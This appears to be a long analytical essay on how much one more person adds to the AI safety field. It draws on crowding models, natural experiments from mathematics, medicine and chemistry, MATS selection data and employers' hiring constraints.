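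AI safety work may have a deadline. If the decisive period is the arrival of AI that people could lose control of, work done afterwards may be worthless, and delaying work can be as bad as never doing it. The next table shows an entrant's work as a share of all the work done by the deadline. It assumes that the field of 1,100 people keeps growing by 25% a year, that returns to accumulated work are logarithmic, and that every person-year before the deadline counts equally.

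| Training the entrant needs first | Decisive period in 3 years | Decisive period in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 part in 3,600 | 1 part in 10,400 |
| 2 years | 1 part in 10,700 | 1 part in 12,000 |
| 4 years | nothing | 1 part in 14,200 |

Someone who is ready to start today is about three times as valuable under an early deadline as under a late one, because fewer people will have contributed by the early date. The date hardly matters for someone who needs two years of training, because a later deadline gives them more time to work but does the same for everyone else. Someone who plans to finish a four-year doctorate first would miss an early deadline completely, unless their doctoral research was itself useful. The same head count can therefore be a reason for an experienced engineer to join the field now and for a first-year student to consider other plans.

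Person-years aren't fully interchangeable, because some work has to happen in sequence. Researchers can't study how a safeguard fails until somebody has built it, and a standards body can't adopt a test that nobody has tried. If a project has five steps that each take a year, adding a thousand people in the final year can't make up for a late start. This favours early work on foundations and on training people who can train others. Other work is better done later, when researchers can examine the systems that cause concern instead of guessing what they will look like. An early researcher may spend years on a kind of AI that companies then abandon.

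AI may do much of the field's later work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers one case in which human and automated researchers are added together and the total is raised to the power λ. If the same held in safety research and AI did ten times as much of the work as people, one more person would add 45% less than without AI at a λ of 0.75, and 91% less if returns to current effort were logarithmic. The paper also considers a case in which AI never becomes capable of some essential tasks. Humans are then the limiting factor, and a person who can do those tasks becomes more valuable as AI takes over the rest. An entrant who expects heavy automation has reason either to start soon or to learn work that AI still does badly, such as judging which results to trust.

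### A published estimate, line by line

Several people have tried to put a number on a safety career. One published estimate counts in *microdooms*, each of which is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe. Its main model has four inputs:

1. The field has 350 people.
2. Its ideal size would be 100,000.
3. A field of that size would lower the risk by 20 percentage points.
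4. Returns are logarithmic, starting from a single person.

The risk reduction from N people is then 20 percentage points multiplied by ln N ÷ ln 100,000, where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 350 people to 351 has a marginal value of 49 microdooms. The marginal value falls to 16 microdooms with 1,100 people in the field, and to 8 with 2,200.

The same estimate includes another model, which allows for heavy-tailed talent by assuming that a tenth of the people have 90% of the impact. It also assumes that the existing field has lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, and divides that by 350 people to get a mean of 286 microdooms per person. The main model implies that the first 350 people lowered the risk by about the same amount, but their average contribution is almost six times the value of the next person. A reader who took 286 as the value of joining would be far too optimistic,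 even if they expected to be as good as the people already there.

In a third model, risk falls linearly by a total of 10 percentage points as the field grows from 350 people to 10,000, or about 10 microdooms per added person. The average and marginal values are the same only because the model assumes that returns never diminish.

The ideal size has little influence on the main result. An ideal size of 10,000 instead of 100,000 raises the result from 49 to 62 microdooms, and a size of one million lowers it to 41. The largest possible reduction matters much more, because the result is proportional to it. The figure of 20 percentage points is an assumption that no measurement supports, and if it were 2 points, the 351st person would be worth about 5 microdooms.

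The model also leaves out replaceability, the time a new researcher needs to train, and the possibility that the work does harm. Some critics believe that past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. If there were a 10% chance that the field's work raises risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, the expected value would fall by a fifth.

A university student's 2026 estimate includes more of these factors. The student assumed that each doubling of accumulated research cuts the risk by 5%, and credited an entrant with only 30% of their work because someone else might have done the rest. The student also assumed that the entrant would have 3.6 working years before AI matches people across most cognitive work, and counted these as 1.7 years because beginners produce less. By this estimate, the entrant's work does as much good as giving about $5 million a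 year to highly effective health charities.

Then a member of the forecasting group the student had relied on pointed out a mistake. The student had given the group's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe as 0.75%, when it was 25%. The date for advanced AI also came from a forecast the group now considers outdated. The student left the calculation online to illustrate what very sceptical assumptions imply. The risk estimate was wrong by a factor of 33, while the dispute over whether doubling the field reduces a newcomer's value by 16% or 50% involves a difference of less than a factor of two.

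Averting one microdoom would save 8,000 of the people now alive in expectation, so even the 8 microdooms averted by one more researcher in a field of 2,200 would be worth 64,000 lives. Almost any useful career in preventing global catastrophes therefore looks better than an ordinary one. Crowding still matters for choosing between similar options, such as AI safety and preventing pandemics. Someone making that choice would need to do the same calculation for both, and a factor of two could change the answer.

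## What happened when other research fields grew suddenly

Other sciences offer some evidence on how much an extra researcher adds. Economists look for *natural experiments*, in which an outside event, such as the fall of a government, sends people or money into some fields but not others. The unaffected fields show roughly what would have happened without the event. Comparing large fields with small ones isn't enough, because people flock to fields that are already doing well.

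### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

For most of the Soviet period, Soviet mathematicians had little contact with the West. The authorities read the letters they sent abroad and required them to get special permission to publish in foreign journals. As a result, Soviet and American mathematicians specialised in different things. In the late 1980s, Soviet authors published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers in statistics for every American one. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States.

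Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, used this difference in specialities to measure the effect on the Americans. They scored about 29,000 American mathematicians by how closely the fields they had published in before 1990 matched the Soviet mix, and compared how the output of high and low scorers changed after 1992. The low scorers make a reasonable comparison group because they gained few rivals and few useful ideas. Only 5% of references in the ten most American fields were to papers in Soviet-dominated fields. Hardly anyone had foreseen the collapse, so Americans can't have picked their specialities with it in mind.

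Some Americans benefited from what the newcomers knew. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for twenty years, and found that a Soviet visitor knew how to approach it. But in the data as a whole, competition outweighed such benefits. An American mathematician whose fields matched the Soviet mix perfectly lost 0.13 papers a year relative to one whose fields were uncorrelated with it. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the 6.8 that the average American published.

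Few Americans were near the top of that scale, though. Among those who supervised doctoral students after 1992, the average correlation with the Soviet mix was 0.09, which implies a loss of only about 3%. The influx mainly harmed specialists in Soviet-style fields, especially young ones. Among mathematicians in the first ten years of their careers, it roughly tripled the yearly chance that those with full overlap would stop publishing, relative to those with none. Borjas and Doran found no clear effect on this measure for more experienced mathematicians.

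The quarter of Americans whose work overlapped most with the émigrés' also wrote nearly a fifth fewer papers that ranked in the most-cited tenth. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré seem to have avoided this decline, but they produced no more highly cited papers than before. They may also have differed from other Americans to begin with, since co-authors were not assigned at random.

To estimate the effect on American mathematics as a whole, Borjas and Doran projected each person's output from their career before 1992. They projected that the Americans would publish about 9,480 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. The Americans published 8,870, and the émigrés published another 370 while working in the US. The total was slightly below the projection, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second comparison, which ran to 2008, the total was slightly above the projected output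 without the influx, again within the margin of error.

These results show how far average and marginal value can diverge. The émigrés averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, four times the American figure, but adding 336 of them did not measurably raise the number of papers published by American mathematicians and émigrés combined.

The main reason seems to be that the number of research jobs hardly changed. Between 1990 and 1994, full-time faculty in mathematics departments that award doctorates rose from 6,008 to 6,147, and the number fell in the strongest 82 departments. Federal money for university research in mathematics declined slightly over the decade. The head of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for help in absorbing the newcomers, and all 54 refused. The losses were at least as large after 2000 as before, probably because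 few people who leave research return.

A comparison between countries suggests that journal space was another limit. China received no Soviet émigrés and Japan only seven, but their mathematicians still had to compete with Soviet authors for journal pages. Losses were generally larger in countries that took in more émigrés and in those whose mathematicians published more in international journals. These two factors account for about 80% of the differences in losses among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, but ten countries is a very small sample. Among 26 countries, the share drops to between 17% and 37%.

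Paper counts are also an imperfect measure of what mathematics gained or lost. Citations to the combined work rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount, so the émigrés' theorems may have been somewhat more interesting than the ones they displaced. But a modest theorem that nobody proved might have led to an important one later. The data don't cover what displaced mathematicians achieved in other jobs.

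### Money that arrived faster than people

The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the US, doubled between 1998 and 2003. Universities expanded and hired many young researchers, often on salaries that depended on grants. When the budget stopped growing, a larger pool of applicants had to compete for it.

Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, studied the episode to learn how a large budget increase affects the job market for scientists. They concluded that scientific careers still had problems likely to deter many young people. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the doubling apparently produced no dramatic increase in high-quality research and worsened some existing problems, especially for younger researchers.

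This can happen even if the budget doesn't fall. Suppose an agency awards four-year grants and its budget has been growing by 15% a year. Each year it can replace the grants that expire and use the additional money to start more. In the first year without growth, it can only replace the expiring grants, which were awarded when the budget was much smaller. The number of new grants drops by about a third, just as the people hired during the boom begin to apply for their own.

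The NIH doubling is weaker evidence than the Soviet influx. It affected most of American medical research at once, so there is no obvious comparison group to show what slower growth would have produced. Freeman and Van Reenen also point out that research takes far longer to produce benefits than a funding cycle lasts, so an assessment made soon after 2003 may have missed some of them. They argue that funders should favour younger researchers over equally competent older ones. A grant pays for training as well as results, and a younger person has more years left to use that training.

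Funding can also grow faster than the supply of researchers. Most spending on research and development goes on salaries, and the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay, so when a government spends more, much of the increase goes to existing scientists as higher wages (Goolsbee 1998, *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*). In US wage data, Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely related to defence.

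Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government funding buys may be 30 to 50% too high. This estimate is inferred from wages, not from a count of discoveries. The funding may also reduce private research, because firms have to match the higher salaries it creates and can then afford less research. Higher pay may attract more students into science over the following decade or two, which would reduce the problem.

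This field had too few trained scientists to fill its posts, so one more was less likely to displace somebody than in mathematics, which had plenty of able people and too few posts.

### German Jewish chemists in the United States

An earlier wave of émigrés had a much more positive effect. After the Nazis came to power in 1933, many Jewish chemists lost their posts in Germany and moved to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compares patents by American inventors in these émigrés' research fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. This comparison allows for the possibility that American invention might have grown in the émigrés' fields anyway, because German chemists had led the world in the early twentieth century.

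Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the German-Jewish émigrés' fields relative to the other fields and remained higher into the 1950s, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

Émigrés may have chosen fields that were already growing quickly in America, so Moser and colleagues also ran the analysis using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they had no reason to consider American prospects. They again found a substantial increase.

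Inventors already active in these fields did not become more productive. The extra patents came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the one for mathematics, where people already in the field also gained little, on average, from their new colleagues. But many more people followed the chemists into their fields, whereas Soviet mathematicians arrived when departments were barely hiring.

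That interpretation goes a little beyond the evidence, because a rise in the number of inventors doesn't show how many jobs or how much money were available. But it fits the setting, since a patent office can grant as many patents as there are valid applications, while journals have limited pages and departments have limited posts.

The 31% figure may overstate the gain for the whole country. If some of the new inventors would otherwise have worked in the comparison fields, their move raised patenting in the fields they joined and lowered it in the comparison fields. Patents also miss some kinds of knowledge. The economists chose chemistry because patents protect chemical inventions unusually well, according to an excerpt from the study that the Cato Institute published. The work of émigré physicists, including those who built the atomic bomb, was often secret and rarely patented.

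Borjas and Doran cite two studies by Fabian Waldinger on the scientists left behind in Germany. One found that doctoral students suffered when their eminent supervisors left, and the other found that the productivity of the departed scientists' colleagues did not fall. If the same holds elsewhere, a newcomer who can supervise is worth more to a field than one who is only a good colleague, and losing a supervisor does more harm than a head count would suggest.

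### Attention is limited too

Even if jobs and funding grow as fast as the number of researchers, each researcher can read only so many papers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected new ideas to have trouble catching on in large fields because overloaded readers judge a new paper by how it relates to work they already know, and because when many ideas arrive at once, none holds people's attention long enough to spread.

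The citation data fit this account. The top 1% of papers in electrical engineering received 8.6% of citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it produced 100,000. Across all subjects, the ranking of the fifty most-cited papers also changed less from year to year as fields grew. On a scale where 1 means the order did not change, the ranking's stability rose from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000.

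Chu and Evans also measured how often a new paper displaces older work. They call a paper disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the papers it was based on. About 49% of papers were disruptive in fields with 1,000 papers a year, 27% in fields with 10,000 and 13% in fields with 100,000.

The measurements may account for some of this. In a small field the leading papers may be only a few citations apart, so their ranking changes by chance every year, while in a large one the gaps are wider. If authors in large fields write longer reference lists, they are also more likely to cite a paper's predecessors along with it, which lowers its disruption score however original it is. Chu and Evans also acknowledge in their supplement that a young field may try many approaches, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it. They found that size mattered even after allowing for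 the passage of time, but they can't rule out other causes. The study is good evidence that large fields look different from small ones, but weaker evidence that adding people makes a field less original.

The deaths of eminent scientists provide a sharper test of whether established researchers hold newcomers back. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. They used software that groups papers by topic to identify 3,076 small subfields where these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. Publication trends in the two groups were the same until the deaths.

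After the scientists died, the number of papers by their former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison group, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Among non-collaborators, the number of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by 38%, but the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere.

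The stars rarely had formal power to keep outsiders out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant panels and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own area. The increase was larger where the star had been more eminent. It also seems to have been larger where the star's collaborators had less influence over funding and journals, though that evidence is less certain.

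A subfield can thus put off newcomers even when it has money and jobs. But the newcomers published less on other subjects, so their total output did not rise. The deaths changed who worked on what, and not all of the new papers should be counted as a gain.

Researchers may also crowd onto the same project. A scientist who wants credit for a discovery has to decide how long to keep improving the work before publishing. Suppose another month would make the result 5% more valuable, and a rival has a 2% chance of publishing first in that month. If being second is worth nothing, the scientist does better to wait. With five such rivals, the risk is nearly 10%, and publishing at once is better.

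Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, developed a model of this kind and tested it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. The archive includes standard measures of each structure's quality, so researchers don't have to rely on citations. According to Clancy, whose newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* covers research on innovation, scientists also report when they took their samples for measurement, which makes it possible to see how many were working on the same protein.

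The proteins that looked most promising in advance attracted the most competition, and scientists finished their structures faster but did the work less well. This pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about being first, which would not be the case if promising proteins were just harder to map. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures would have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. That figure is not a net loss, because finishing sooner also has some value. Still, the extra researchers lowered the quality of results where the science mattered most.

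### Which of these conditions AI safety shares

The studies of entry and funding differ in what grew and what was in short supply.

| Episode | What grew | What was in short supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet mathematicians | Experienced researchers | Posts, research money and journal space | Total number of papers roughly unchanged |
| NIH doubling | Money, then young researchers | Money after 2003 | Harder careers for young researchers |
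| US government research spending | Money | Scientists | Higher pay, less extra research than expected |
| German Jewish chemists | Experienced researchers, then people who followed them | No clear shortage | 31% more patents |

The number of posts has grown much faster in AI safety than it did in mathematics in the 1990s. McAleese's counts suggest that technical AI safety posts have been growing by roughly 16% to 26% a year, whereas American mathematics departments added 2% in four years. Newcomers to AI safety have therefore mostly filled additional posts instead of pushing others out. Mathematics is a better guide to any part of the field that isn't expanding, such as a small research area with one employer, or to a year in which funders stop increasing their grants.

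Journal space is also less of a constraint, since AI researchers can post their papers online, but readers' time is harder to expand. On its own, AI safety would count as a small field by Chu and Evans's standards, with perhaps a thousand technical researchers. But many of its papers compete for readers with general AI papers, and artificial intelligence is among the ten largest subjects in their data.

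AI safety has more in common with medical research during the NIH boom. Money and jobs have grown quickly, many newcomers are young, and one funder supplies over half of the philanthropic money. A field with 1,000 posts that grows by 20% a year and loses 10% of its staff has 300 openings that year. If growth stops, it has only 100, even with no budget cut. A student who judges their chances by this year's openings is assuming that the growth will continue. AI safety has some protection that NIH-funded scientists lacked, because companies and governments pay part of its staff and may not cut back at the same time as philanthropists.

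Goolsbee's result fits the market for experienced people better than the market for beginners. If only a few candidates can lead a research team, additional grants may raise their salaries or move them between organisations. More money for junior posts should buy more work, since these posts attract hundreds of applicants. Even among senior people, AI safety funders probably affect pay less than the US government affected physicists' pay, because the AI industry competes for many of the same people and spends far more.

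The studies of star scientists and protein structures apply to AI safety only by analogy. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields where researchers collaborate in different ways. AI safety does have a few well-known researchers whose agendas many newcomers adopt, and it recruits people from other sciences who might bring new methods. It is unclear whether those recruits hesitate to challenge established approaches, as outsiders seem to have done in the life sciences. Researchers probably have an incentive to rush wherever several teams pursue the same promising result and publishing helps people get jobs. That incentive should be weaker in organisations that pay people to check or maintain existing work.

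Another difference is that the émigré mathematicians and chemists were established scientists, while most applicants to AI safety fellowships are early in their careers and need supervision before they can contribute much. A professor who moves into AI safety with a research programme and the ability to train students is more like the émigré chemists. If employers can hire the people who follow the professor into the field, the professor may add far more than their own papers.

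## Applicants, places and selection in entry programmes

Newcomers without an established research career usually apply for a fellowship first. Few get in, but the acceptance rate depends a good deal on who counts as an applicant.

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

MATS's selection round for summer 2026 is the best documented. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data from May 2026, follows 2,203 applicants through three stages.

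In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model then screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, which removed only 212 people.

In the second stage, language models graded the remaining applications against fixed criteria, which eliminated 1,187 of them. In the empirical research track, which three quarters of applicants had chosen, research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Research experience in a distant subject counted for 60% of its value, so a physicist with a research score of 5 would get 3.

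That left 804 people, who applied to particular *streams*, each led by one or more mentors. The mentors showed interest in 519, usually by inviting them to an interview or a work test, and ranked 189 they wanted to work with. MATS made offers to 126 of these and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

Applying takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes spending 22 hours on the previous MATS round without receiving an offer. They spent four hours on the general form, thirteen on questions from individual streams, two on a coding test, and three on a work test for a mentor they hadn't applied to.

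### Several acceptance rates for one programme

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure counts everyone who entered the first stage. Among those who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%.

In the summer 2026 round, MATS made offers to 5.7% of all applicants and to 16% of those whose applications reached the mentors. The 5.7% rate is the fair one to compare with 4.3%, since both include people who dropped out or failed early.

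The same problem affects the applicant counts. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, another part of the selection analysis, gives 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026. But the two acceptance rates for 2025 imply that roughly 2,400 people started an application that summer. The 2026 figure seems to include everyone who finished the first stage, so much of the increase may come from a change in what counted as complete.

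### The scale across programmes

*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, a 2026 post by the fieldbuilding organisations Kairos and Constellation, projected that twenty research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. Seven programmes for other kinds of work, including journalism, policy placements and founding organisations, would train about 300. The research figure is partly extrapolated from data that end in late 2024, and it counts both full-time and part-time online placements. It is still about as large as the whole field, if 2,000 to 3,000 people work on AI safety and governance.

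Pivotal says it accepts around 3% of applicants and that programmes like it accept between 1% and 5%. yeedrag believed ERA, another full-time fellowship, made offers to about 1% of applicants. SPAR, which is online and unpaid, accepted around 18% in autumn 2025. The paid, in-person programmes therefore have the lowest acceptance rates, but applicants they reject may still find a mentor through a programme like SPAR.

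### Why low rates exaggerate the scarcity of places

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five programmes, which have 60 places each. Every programme accepts 6% of its applicants, yet 300 of the 1,000 people, or 30%, get a place.

One applicant can receive offers from several programmes. yeedrag spent about 61 hours applying to seven programmes and received three offers, two of them for full-time fellowships that winter. yeedrag could take only one of those two, which left the other place for someone else. Adding up applicants across rounds also counts some people more than once, since about 26% of MATS's applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. One cannot work out a person's chance of getting in somewhere from the published rates without knowing how many programmes a typical applicant tries.

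Applicants' chances also vary widely around the average. In a comment on Pivotal's post *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a discouraged applicant suspected that a few people have a very good chance and most have almost none. The MATS data partly support this. Even among applicants who reached the third stage, mentors almost never ranked those with the lowest scores.

Zurek found that many fellowships, including at least a few for governance and policy, accept fewer people than they have room for. Adding places would not help these programmes. Either too few applicants meet their standards, or the programmes set those standards too high or fail to recognise people who meet them.

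A commenter had the impression that fellowships get more competitive every year. A member of Pivotal's staff replied that acceptance rates had probably stayed about level for two years because the number of places had grown along with interest. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. The staff member also thought the best fellows had become more exceptional, while the standard for the last person admitted had hardly changed.

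This was a rough guess, but MATS's acceptance rates of 4.3% in 2025 and 5.7% in 2026 are consistent with it. MATS's rate fell steeply earlier, between 2022 and 2025. MATS has since moved from two rounds a year to three, which adds places without making any single round larger. Even at a constant acceptance rate, a growing programme rejects more people. A programme that accepts 5% of 1,000 applicants rejects 950, and if its applicants and places both double, it rejects 1,900.

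### How well selection works

If programmes could identify the best future researchers, the people they turn away would matter less to the field. The May 2026 analysis is the most detailed evidence on whether they can, but it has no named author. It most likely comes from MATS staff or someone working for them, because the text calls MATS's scoring system "our composite" and draws on applicants' records and mentors' private evaluations. However, MATS doesn't seem to have announced it. Its tables are more reliable than its summaries, which sometimes contradict them.

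Its best-supported finding concerns CodeSignal, an online coding test. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares three rounds between winter 2025 and winter 2026. In a random pair of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher test score 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But fellows' scores had almost no correlation with the ratings mentors later gave them (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three rounds). With nearly 200 fellows across the rounds, even a modest positive correlation among fellows is unlikely.

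Coding ability may still matter, because mentors rate only the people MATS admits, who differ less from each other than applicants in general do. Statisticians call this *range restriction*, and it weakens correlations. When a programme selects on several qualities, someone admitted with a poor coding score also usually had other strengths. yeedrag knew of people MATS had admitted with 480 points out of 600, when the average applicant had 540.

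A small example shows how this can hide a real effect. It has sixteen applicants, one for each combination of coding and research scores from 1 to 4. Each research point adds one point to a fellow's later performance, and each coding point adds half a point. The programme adds the two scores and admits the six applicants with a total of at least 6.

| Coding score | Research scores of those admitted | Their later performance | Average performance |
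|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 4.5, 5.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 |

Among the six fellows, coding scores are uncorrelated with performance, although coding helped all of them. The programme mistakenly gave coding as much weight as research when coding mattered half as much, so it admitted strong coders who were weak researchers. MATS may have made a similar mistake. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight, which is reasonable even if coding matters. MATS still includes a coding assessment of three to five hours in its empirical track for winter 2027.

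Other information from the application predicted ratings better, but not reliably. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines test scores, education and, for the two later rounds, reviewers' judgements of things like publications and motivation. These features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in ratings in the three rounds, where 100% would mean that the application predicted every fellow's rating exactly. The accompanying summary gives "less than 25%", which is true of only one round.

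Each of these figures comes from 55 to 67 fellows. In a group of sixty, seven features unrelated to the ratings would still appear to explain about 12% of the variance. Range restriction, by contrast, lowers the figures. The features might therefore predict much more, or somewhat less, across all applicants than they did among fellows.

MATS's newer scoring system did no better in a separate check. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run one of MATS's streams and set their own five-hour engineering task, which 87 applicants completed. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of only 0.05 between MATS's score and applicants' results on the task. These 87 people had already passed several rounds of selection, so the correlation across all applicants is probably stronger.

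The ratings are also an imperfect measure. Mentors marked fellows separately on subject skills, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, but the four marks tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that each mentor formed one overall impression. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds. Fellows may have been equally good throughout, or they may have improved while mentors came to expect more.

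In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues report a similar problem in medicine. They compared application data with later performance in five emergency medicine training programmes and found that the factors used in selection did not correlate with how well new doctors did. Their data, too, covered only applicants who had been admitted.

Administrative errors add to the noise in selection. SPAR first rejected yeedrag from every project, although two mentors had wanted to accept yeedrag, and reversed the decision only after the mentors got in touch.

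When a typical fellow turns down an offer, the replacement from the waiting list is probably about as good, as far as anyone can tell in advance. One more applicant of that standard therefore adds little to the programme, while one more place with a good mentor adds nearly the full value of a fellow. An exceptional applicant adds more than a typical one, provided that selectors can recognise them.

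### What fellows do afterwards

According to MATS, 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded a safety start-up. Its website now puts the share working in AI safety or security at 75% for everyone who finished before 2026. The newer figure includes people who had less time to find a job, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that prospects have worsened.

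The results of alumni surveys depend heavily on who answers. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, but only 72 people, or 46% of those who had finished the programme, had replied. The true share could have been anywhere from 36%, if all the non-respondents had left the field, to 90%, if they had all stayed. Neither extreme is plausible, but people who leave the field have less reason to respond.

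A survey from 2025 has the same weakness. Its 123 respondents chose to take part, and the selection analysis treats their answers as an upper limit on what MATS achieves. Of these, 32 said the programme had given them better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may mainly help one candidate get a job ahead of another. It can also help an employer choose the right candidate.

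The data for other programmes are weaker. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and Pivotal, and estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety. Clay used AI tools and personal judgement to decide who counted, without a formal definition, and calls the result directional. The sample omits anyone who doesn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have moved to other work may be less likely to mention it. Clay also estimated that 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

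In Clay's data, 11% of fellows went on to another fellowship. The share was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA. One reader thought this was natural, since some people need six months to change careers and others need three. But repeat fellowships mean that the yearly total of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows counts some people twice.

The 80% figure is very unlikely to hold for all twenty research programmes. If 80% of 2,000 fellows entered the field each year, the field would gain 1,600 people, more than half its present size even on a generous count. The head counts suggest much slower growth. Some fellows already work in the field, and others return to their studies. Many of the rest, especially from short or part-time programmes, probably do something else.

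Company programmes lead more directly to employment. More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past rounds later joined Anthropic to work full time on safety.

Even a perfectly measured employment rate would not show how much a programme had achieved, because programmes choose able and committed people, many of whom would have found safety work anyway. If 80% of fellows and 50% of equally good people without a place ended up in the field, the fellowship would have raised the share by 30 percentage points. If 75% of those without a place ended up in the field, the increase would be only five points.

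### The people who don't get in

Nobody seems to have published the second figure. Programmes report on their alumni, but hardly any information exists about the many more people they reject.

Returning applicants are the main exception. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants in MATS's summer 2026 round and 6.2% of new ones. Among those who reached the third stage of the empirical track, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%. That gap is still large, though the accompanying text plays it down.

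Some returning applicants had probably improved, and others may have learned how to write a better application. The most discouraged and least suitable people also tend not to reapply, which would make the returning group look better even if nobody had learned anything. MATS didn't ask which round people had applied to before or how far they had got, so the data can't separate these explanations.

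That summer, 567 applicants were returning, compared with about 4,800 completed applications in the four previous rounds. Many of those 4,800 came from the same people, and some led to a place, but a large number of past applicants evidently didn't return. They may have found a job in the field, joined another programme, gone back to their old career or decided to wait, and the field loses a different amount of talent in each case.

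Zurek suspects that the field loses many promising people through fairly random rejections, and suggests telling applicants who narrowly miss out how close they came and letting them skip the first stage when they apply elsewhere. This would help much more if a single rejection now makes many of them give up than if most already find another way in.

MATS could estimate how much a place affects someone's career by tracing the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list and comparing them with the lowest-ranked fellows who got an offer. Selection is imprecise near the cut-off, so the two groups should be similar in ability, and a later difference in their careers would be reasonable evidence of the place's effect.

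## Supervision, hiring and unevenly filled roles

After a fellowship, most newcomers need an employer that can both pay and supervise them. A shortage of supervisors helps explain why organisations with money and hundreds of applicants leave posts empty.

### Why employers with money don't hire

The most direct evidence comes from the 23 interviews that John Teichman conducted for MATS. The interviewees worked at AI companies, nonprofits, safety businesses, think tanks, government bodies and foundations.

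Senior researchers at technical employers can each guide only a few juniors, so these employers look for people who can set their own direction and contribute immediately, which usually means people with experience. A bad hire would waste supervision that employers can't replace, so they rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they know. Ordinary academic references help little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

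The same worry explains two requests that seem to conflict. Some employers wanted to observe candidates for longer than a three-month fellowship, which often doesn't show whether someone can do research independently or does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

Supervision wasn't the only obstacle. Some large organisations had the capacity to grow but couldn't get internal approval for more posts.

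Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, gave a similar account in January 2026 on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Hiring managers had told him that they had the money and the need to hire, but that candidates fell short. In a fast-growing team, an employer asks whether a new person is worth the extra management and could soon manage others. Kidd believed that one person in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them.

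Teichman's study reports impressions and doesn't say how many of the 23 mentioned supervision. Few interviews concerned governance. MATS chose the organisations and trains people to work at them, so it has an interest in the findings. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 study, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, had held up, the reply was that MATS hadn't formally checked. A comment on the 2024 study does offer some support from outside MATS. It quotes Anthropic's interpretability team, which wrote in April 2024 that a lack of managers would probably limit its growth.

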